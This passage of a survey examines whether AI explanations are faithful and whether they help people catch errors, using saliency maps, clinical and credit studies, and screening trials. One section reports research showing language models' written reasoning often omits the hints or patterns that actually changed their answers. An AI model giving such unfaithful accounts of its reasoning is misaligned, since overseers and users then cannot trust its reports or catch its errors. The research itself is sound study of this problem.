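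Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same when the researchers randomised the layers nearest the output. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing because people also attend to edges. Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test.

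Later tests on medical images were also discouraging. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. It checked whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed consistent after the network was retrained. Every method failed at least one test.

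In a critique of the randomisation test, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower layers' response to the image intact, so even a good method should produce somewhat similar heat maps before and after. They also show that meaningless noise can score well. A heat map that passes the test could therefore still misrepresent why the network flagged a particular patient.

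### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write fluent reasons for the output in almost any case. It writes them as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the output.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. When they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, the models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for A on other grounds.

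In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would not have learned what had changed the answer.

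The measured rate of unfaithful reasoning depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X, and counted how often a model consistently gave contradictory answers with an argument for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned first. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning is more dependable when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that can decide to refuse a claim without written reasoning does not need to write down what it relied on.

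All these studies tested models' explanations of their own answers. A lender might instead ask a language model to explain the output of a separate credit model. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (February 2026). They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), on 39,239 past loans with 24 features each. They ranked the features behind each prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and the model's weights for the logistic regression.

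In the first task, the language models received the ranking and had to return it unchanged. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude changed delinquencies in the past two years to the past two months. Because the task allowed only feature names, this shows that the models can copy a list when told to, but not that they can turn one into accurate prose.

In the second task, they saw the borrower's data and the predicted chance of default but no ranking, and had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share of the four features they named that matched the calculated top four.

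| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, the language models did little better, and sometimes worse, than picking four of the 24 features at random, which would match about 17% on average. Giving them two worked examples helped, but for XGBoost only five of 1,500 lists had all four features right.

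The language models had no access to the credit models' workings, so they could only guess. Geng and colleagues suggest that they relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Some of the mismatch for XGBoost may also come from SHAP, because its rankings are an imperfect record of what the model did. This is a less plausible reason for the mismatch with logistic regression, whose score just adds up each factor's contribution. More recent language models might guess better. But a list of plausible credit factors would look reasonable to an applicant even if it was wrong, so Geng and colleagues recommend using language models only to put separately calculated rankings into words.

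### When an unfaithful explanation is worse than none

A doctor who gets a warning without reasons knows they are missing and may order another test. If the warning comes with a convincing but false reason, she may feel that she has already checked the warning. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) warns that misleading estimates of how much each feature contributed to a prediction can lead decision-makers to the wrong causes.

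The expected-harm model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faithful explanation raises the share of errors that staff catch by 10 percentage points, and an unfaithful one lowers it by 20 points because it reassures them. If half the explanations are faithful, the share of errors caught falls by 5 points on average. Two-thirds of explanations would have to be faithful to prevent a drop, before counting the time staff spend reading them.

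Below that point, the harm grows with the cost of a missed error. If 5% of outputs are wrong and each missed error costs $2,000, the half-faithful explanations add an average of $5 of harm per decision. If each costs $1 million, they add $2,500.

An unfaithful explanation can do more damage when people rely on it before a system goes into use. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. If a hospital approves a scanner's software because its heat maps highlight the right organ, a hidden fault could affect every patient the software assesses.

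A lender or hospital can test some explanations by removing the stated reason and running the case again. If a lender tells an applicant that she was refused because of missed payments, but the result is the same after those payments are removed from her record, the explanation may be wrong. The test can also make a true explanation look false. If an applicant has two problems, each serious enough for a refusal, removing only one will not change the result.

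## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

People who use decision support can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. An explanation makes their work safer only if they reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" for this ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. They left several experiments out of their review because those measured only accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI, both of which can rise without anyone catching more errors.

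### Accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

Suppose staff check 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares two invented explanations.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 14 | 74 |

Explanation A makes staff trust the outputs more, so they accept 86 instead of 72. Because most outputs are right, staff make ten more correct decisions overall, but they catch two fewer errors. Explanation B improves accuracy less than A, but only B helps staff catch more errors, which accounts for all of its improvement.

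How much this matters depends on how severe the errors are. If rejecting a right output wastes $100, A saves $1,200 over the 100 outputs. But it also lets two more errors through, so it does more harm than good if each uncaught error costs over $600. A would be an improvement for film suggestions but probably a danger for cancer scans. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement in both.

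In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a pattern closer to A than to B. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model, gave advice on each price based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice. Separately, half saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

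Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" more loosely, to mean the share of final decisions that were correct. Explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points among people who also saw the two separate assessments. The results look different when the decisions are split by whether the advice was right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
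|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row is statistically clear, but the fall in the second could easily be chance. Given the study's margin of error, explanations could have lowered the share of errors caught by up to about eight points or raised it by up to about four. The ten-point rise that the invented lender needed to break even on its checks is therefore unlikely.

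The separate assessments did more harm, as participants rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice with them on screen and 41.9% without them. Participants took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as confirmation of the advice, but did nothing different when the two conflicted. The researchers had made the advice right equally often in both situations, so agreement was not evidence that it was right. Outside the experiment it often would be, which makes the participants' mistake easier to understand.

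Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the model's advice. They were right in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on what they saw, while the model alone was right in 75%. They rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. When people reject this much correct advice, almost anything that makes them agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy. Participants received a fixed payment, so wrong answers didn't reduce their pay.

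### Obvious faults that clinicians missed

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

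Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their accuracy of 73.0% served as the baseline. In the next six, they also saw a model's predictions. Three of these cases used a standard model, and three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

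| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with heat maps. Jabbour and colleagues put the difference at 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that this common type of explanation did not reduce the harm. But their confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps could have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced it further.

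The heat maps for the age-biased model showed its fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. Instead, clinicians who saw the biased predictions were more likely to diagnose a condition the patient didn't have.

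The clinicians may not have known how to read the maps. A bright patch over a collarbone might mean that the model is broken, but a clinician could mistake it for a harmless quirk of the software. Jabbour and her colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the maps better than the participants, who treat these patients. The study was also a web survey, so participants couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

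In a study of neurosurgeons, heat maps added little to an AI's predictions, even though the predictions were generally helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. They always worked in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

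### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

AI training didn't protect doctors from wrong recommendations in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

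Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

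The trial had no group that worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with faulty advice would have done better alone. It also didn't vary whether the advice came with an explanation, so although it is evidence of overreliance among trained professionals, it doesn't show whether better explanations would have reduced it.

A larger 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy based on three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

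The traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to check, without giving reasons for a diagnosis. This may have been more useful to them than an argument for each recommendation. Because the group received both signals, the trial can't separate their effects. The overall score also doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more good advice along with the bad.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

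*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People who got an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't when the maze was hard, but about as many when it was easy.

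Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh drawbacks and benefits, though not always consciously, when deciding whether to solve a problem alone, check an AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation changes what people do only if it makes checking much easier.

A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let q be the chance, as the user sees it, that the output is wrong. Let B be what catching an error is worth to the user, and k the effort of the easiest way to check, in the same units. The user checks when

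q × B > k

If a participant thinks one answer in five is wrong and earns $1 for catching an error, checking an answer is worth up to 20 cents of effort. The costs in the table are invented.

| Maze | Effort to solve it alone | Effort to check the explanation | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 cents | 5 cents | Solves the maze | Checks the explanation |
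| Hard, with a clear explanation | 50 cents | 10 cents | Accepts the answer | Checks the explanation |
| Hard, with a confusing explanation | 50 cents | 45 cents | Accepts the answer | Accepts the answer |

The second row is the only one where the explanation leads the participant to catch errors she would have missed. In the first row she would have caught them without the explanation, and in the third she still doesn't check. This matches Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that overreliance fell more when they made the explanation easier to understand.

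If catching an error earned $3 instead of $1, checking would be worth up to 60 cents, and the participant would check in all three rows. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose, as the account predicts. In another study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand or the maze was hard.

Earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them required doing much of the task. Some experiments asked people to answer questions about a passage and showed them an AI's answer with its reasons. Checking those reasons means reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. The same problem arises when an AI estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph and explains the total by listing an estimate for each ingredient.

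B depends on what the checker stands to gain or lose, not on how much an error would harm someone else. People therefore don't check more when the potential harm is severe unless they care about the person affected or their employer holds them accountable for errors.

Users also have less reason to check a system that is rarely wrong. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its users know it, checking an output for a $1 reward gains them only one cent on average, so they would skip even the clear explanation. A system with rare but deadly errors would need explanations that take almost no effort to check, or users who treat each case as if a great deal depended on it.

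### From mazes to medicine

Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it, but a heat map doesn't give a clinician a similarly direct way to check a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. Even if the heat map highlights the lungs, she still has to look at the patient's history, blood tests and X-ray to decide whether the model is right, and by then she has made her own diagnosis. On the cost-benefit account, we would expect such a heat map to do little to help her catch wrong diagnoses.

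The results for the biased models are harder to explain with this account. A highlight on the bones should make it easy to see that a pneumonia prediction has gone wrong, yet it didn't help. This is consistent with the account if the clinicians didn't know what the highlight meant, because an explanation they can't interpret is hard to check, however simple it looks. But almost any result could be explained in the same way. To test the account properly in medicine, researchers would need to measure how long clinicians take to check an explanation before finding out whether it reduces overreliance.

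Other evidence also suggests that it matters whether people can check an AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its outputs became harder to verify independently. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance on it better than whether the claim came with an explanation.

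This suggests that the content of a reason matters more than whether there is one. A loan officer has nothing to look up if a lender's software attributes a high-risk rating to the applicant's resemblance to past defaulters, but if it attributes the rating to an unpaid debt of $3,000, she can ask the applicant about the debt. A doctor could likewise check the asthma rule in the pneumonia project against what she already knew about asthma.

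### What the averages leave out

Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses. One, of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The other found that AI predictions improved people's performance, but that predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone.

The first result uses a demanding comparison. If a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone and in 80% with an AI that is right in 85%, the AI has helped her considerably, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone. Adding her as a check on the AI would therefore lower accuracy, though the pairing would still be good for a patient whose doctor would otherwise work alone.

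The second bears directly on explanations, but an average of zero can mean that none had any effect or that some helped and others misled. A newer review by Raees and Papangelis is consistent with the latter. It found 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people could tell right advice from wrong. Attempts to improve this ability, which weren't limited to explanations, worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. The review counts studies without weighting them by size, so it can't give an average effect, but it suggests that results differ a lot from one design to another.

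Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so someone who accepted every output without reading the explanations would have scored perfectly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues raise a similar problem with experiments in which the AI is much more accurate than its users. If explanations improve performance in these experiments, they may have helped people understand the advice or encouraged blind trust in a system that is usually right. Researchers can tell the two apart by reporting results separately for cases where the advice was wrong, as Mishra and colleagues did.

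### Expertise, time and consequences

Experts have more knowledge to check an output against, but they still defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

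| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The experiment didn't test explanations, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped one group more than another. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, an unusually high rate, and radiologists who had seen fewer errors might have been even less suspicious.

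Experience could also make people more likely to be misled by an explanation that fits what they already believe. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), participants decided whether to invest money with borrowers who might not repay it. Some saw how much each of a borrower's characteristics had contributed to an AI's prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The explanations changed how much weight participants gave each characteristic and shifted their beliefs unevenly. The researchers interpret this uneven shift as confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence more readily when it agrees with one's views.

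Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could reinforce stereotypes. A loan officer who already distrusts young borrowers might feel vindicated when an explanation includes the applicant's age, and pay less attention when it doesn't. She would then become more confident in wrong outputs that fit her bias, which are the errors she most needs to catch.

People rely too much on AI even when they aren't rushed. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the interface in the used-car experiment made people spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Lack of time makes checking harder, and a nurse with several sepsis alerts to answer may have less time than the doctors did, so these experiments probably understate the problem in a busy ward.

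Making people slow down doesn't solve the problem by itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that made people think before using the AI's help, for example by making them wait for its explanation. The delay made people more sceptical but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They accepted fewer of both, and their overall performance was no better than without AI.

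In most of these experiments, a wrong answer would have harmed no one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks. A doctor might take more care with a real patient, whom she can also examine and see again the next day, or she might take less care at the end of a long shift.

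One trial with real patients found less sign of copying than the experiments would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's help with those of doctors who hadn't, and a statistical test could barely distinguish them. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the notes could also be similar because the chatbot had reached the same conclusions as the doctors, and the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with faulty advice.

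### Severity is still mostly untested

None of these experiments varied how much harm a wrong answer would do while keeping the task the same. All the patients in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had acute respiratory failure. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied what participants could earn, but nobody else stood to lose anything. The maze and X-ray tasks also differ in difficulty, who took part and how easy it is to check an answer, so a difference in results might have nothing to do with how much harm a wrong answer would do.

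The wider literature has little more evidence on whether the stakes affect how well explanations help people catch errors. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies by subject area, participants' expertise and how realistic the AI was, but not by how high the stakes were. The subject areas they list are education, business and leisure, and 20 of the studies used novices. Earlier studies that varied the stakes measured how much people said they wanted an explanation or whether they chose to see one, not how many errors they caught with it.

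Researchers could test directly whether the stakes change the effect of explanations by giving clinicians the same symptoms, AI advice and error rate, and varying only the consequences of a mistake. They could tell half the clinicians that a mistake would delay treatment for a condition that kills within hours, and the other half that the condition usually clears up without treatment. Half of each group would also see explanations. The researchers would then compare how much explanations change how often clinicians reject wrong advice, and right advice, at each level of severity.

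Testing whether higher stakes change how explanations affect clinicians would require a large study. To compare the effect between two groups as precisely as Jabbour and colleagues measured it in one, researchers would need about four times as many participants, or some 1,800 clinicians. They would also have to persuade participants to treat a written description of a dying patient as seriously as a real case. Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say whether clinicians read explanations more carefully when a mistake could kill, or whether fear of a mistake makes them stick with the AI's answer.

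## What can protect people when no explanation is available?

A hospital that can't explain an automated system's output can still test the system, send doubtful cases to a person, have staff review its outputs, track its results and let patients appeal. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these safeguards can replace an explanation.

### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that careful testing can replace explanations in much of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium affects mood. They were right to use both drugs because the evidence showed that patients benefited. London argues that if such evidence justifies a drug, it also justifies a diagnostic program. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because it is easier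 to understand will miss diseases it could have found. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward uses of opaque systems, but calls the comparison with drugs the best objection to its own view.

London adds that convincing reasons can be wrong. Surgeons removed far more of the breast than they needed to on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, and trials later showed that the theory was false. He also reads the pneumonia project differently from people who cite it in favour of explanations. He thinks the mistake would have been to use the model to decide whom to send home when nobody had tested it for that decision.

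Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine quoted in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), gives the example of software that predicts a patient will die within 24 hours. By then it is too late to treat the patient, and the doctor needs to call the family. To make that call, the doctor only needs to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right. But Shah limits this argument to settings like medicine, where software rarely makes the decision. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system refuses someone a loan, a job interview or bail.

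The comparison with drugs has two weak points. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why a patient needs it, because she made the diagnosis herself. If an opaque system makes the diagnosis, she can't explain that either. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas many software tests only compare outputs with known answers. London accepts this second point and wants trials that measure a system's effects on patients before hospitals rely on it, which is a much higher standard than a good accuracy score.

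### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can follow directly. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She calls it a myth that models people can follow are necessarily less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful facts such as age or income, she says, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

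Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

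On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

This comparison shows that a court gains little from a secret formula, but it is weaker evidence about complex models, because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant to those. On a fixed set of data, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in how well they predicted failures. Seeing what the models were doing helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm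 would have.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says, however, that many interesting real-world problems are beyond simple models. *Stop comparing spells*, which favours interpretable methods, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five familiar measurements and catches 75% of cases, while the other combines hundreds of variables and catches 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model would warn staff about 100 more. The paper argues that such gaps often exist because nobody has put enough work into the simpler model. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two today.

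Rudin's proposed rule would let the hospital choose the opaque model, because it would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests making companies report how well an interpretable model does. She has never seen a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she accepts that one could exist. Her disagreement with London is therefore partly about how often accuracy and interpretability conflict. Developers can find this out by building both kinds of model and comparing them.

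People may not notice a model's mistakes even when the model is interpretable. *No silver bullet* argues that people often can't tell by inspecting even a simple model which facts were enough to settle a prediction. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Microsoft Research in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. When an apartment was unusual (for example, it had more bathrooms than bedrooms), people who could see the model's calculations were more likely to accept its poor estimate than people who couldn't.

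### The needs of the person who decides

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter, but points out that an accurate system doesn't produce good results by itself if a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

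Buijsman argues that a decision-maker needs reasons so that she can judge whether to follow an output in a particular case. Other people need reasons so that they can correct her mistakes. A claimant who accepts all the facts in her file but disputes the insurer's conclusion can't argue against reasoning she has never seen.

However, bad results without reasons don't prove that giving reasons would improve them. Buijsman acknowledges that most studies of current explanation methods found little or no benefit, which he attributes to the methods' failure to make systems understandable. He also accepts that an argument from results gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better decisions in practice.

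He therefore recommends changing what the system does. One sepsis tool he describes suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help tell them apart, but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician, who can explain it from the test results. At a health insurer, software pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI, so everyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who refused it.

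These arrangements give people an explanation of the decision even though nobody can explain the software, but they don't remove the software's influence. If the sepsis tool consistently fails to suggest a certain test, clinicians who rely on the tool may not think to order that test.

### Validation: a trial of breast screening

The best evidence for London's position comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it did not show how it had arrived at the score.

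A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

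| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the share of healthy women recalled was about the same. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but that is a difference of 11 cases and could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, which shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure and may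 have been better.

It is also unclear how much the extra detections helped. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer, so many of the additional cases would probably have surfaced later or never caused symptoms. Finding a cancer years early may save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms does harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence.

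MASAI is still much stronger evidence than an accuracy score, because it tested the software together with the radiologists who used it. It supports using an opaque system alongside radiologists, but not letting the software read mammograms alone, since at least one radiologist read every image.

### What the trial doesn't cover

The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the software worked equally well across ethnic groups. A clinic with different patients or less experienced staff can't assume it would get the same results.

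A change of equipment can disrupt an AI system. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a British example. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the share of women a commercial AI system would have recalled roughly tripled, although the AI itself hadn't changed. A validation study completed before the upgrade would not have detected the problem. The paper concludes that each version of the machines' software needed its own threshold for recalling women, and reports that calibrating the AI's threshold cut the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%.

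Developers also update the AI. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version, but both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that installs the new version is using software the trial didn't test, so it needs to check at least how many mammograms now go to a second reader.

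### Referral: Chow's rule

A system can also refer uncertain cases to a person. The standard rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C.-K. Chow in 1957, is to refer a case when the expected loss from acting on the system's answer is greater than the loss from a referral.

Suppose an error costs 100 and a referral costs 5, in any units. If the system is right with probability p, acting on its answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100. It should refer the case when

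(1 − p) × 100 > 5, which means p < 0.95

In general, the confidence threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a referral to the loss from an error. If a referral has a loss of 5 and an error has a loss of 1,000, the system should refer any case in which its confidence is below 99.5%. If an error has a loss of only 10, the system can act whenever its confidence is above 50%. The rule uses the severity of an error to decide when to involve a person, and nobody needs to know how the system reached its answer.

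The calculation assumes that the person always gets referred cases right. If she is wrong in 10% of them, the expected loss from a referral is 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 15, and the threshold falls to 85%. A hospital that overestimates its staff's accuracy will refer too many cases, and the extra workload could make staff even less accurate.

A bigger problem is that the rule relies on the system's stated confidence. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) notes that this approach needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 97% of the answers given with 97% confidence should be right. The table shows the results for 1,000 such answers when each error counts as a loss of 100 and each referral as a loss of 5.

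| Share of answers that are right | Errors if the system acts | Cost of acting | Cost of referring all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, as stated | 30 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 85% | 150 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Under the rule, the system acts in both rows because the rule uses only the stated 97%, and this triples the cost in the second row. Overconfidence is a particular danger in cases unlike those a system learned from, which is also where a person's judgement could help most. A pneumonia model could have been highly confident that asthma patients were at low risk, so their cases would never have been referred to a doctor as doubtful.

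Developers can check calibration by grouping past answers according to stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. They have to repeat the check when the patients, equipment or software change.

### Human review as a policy

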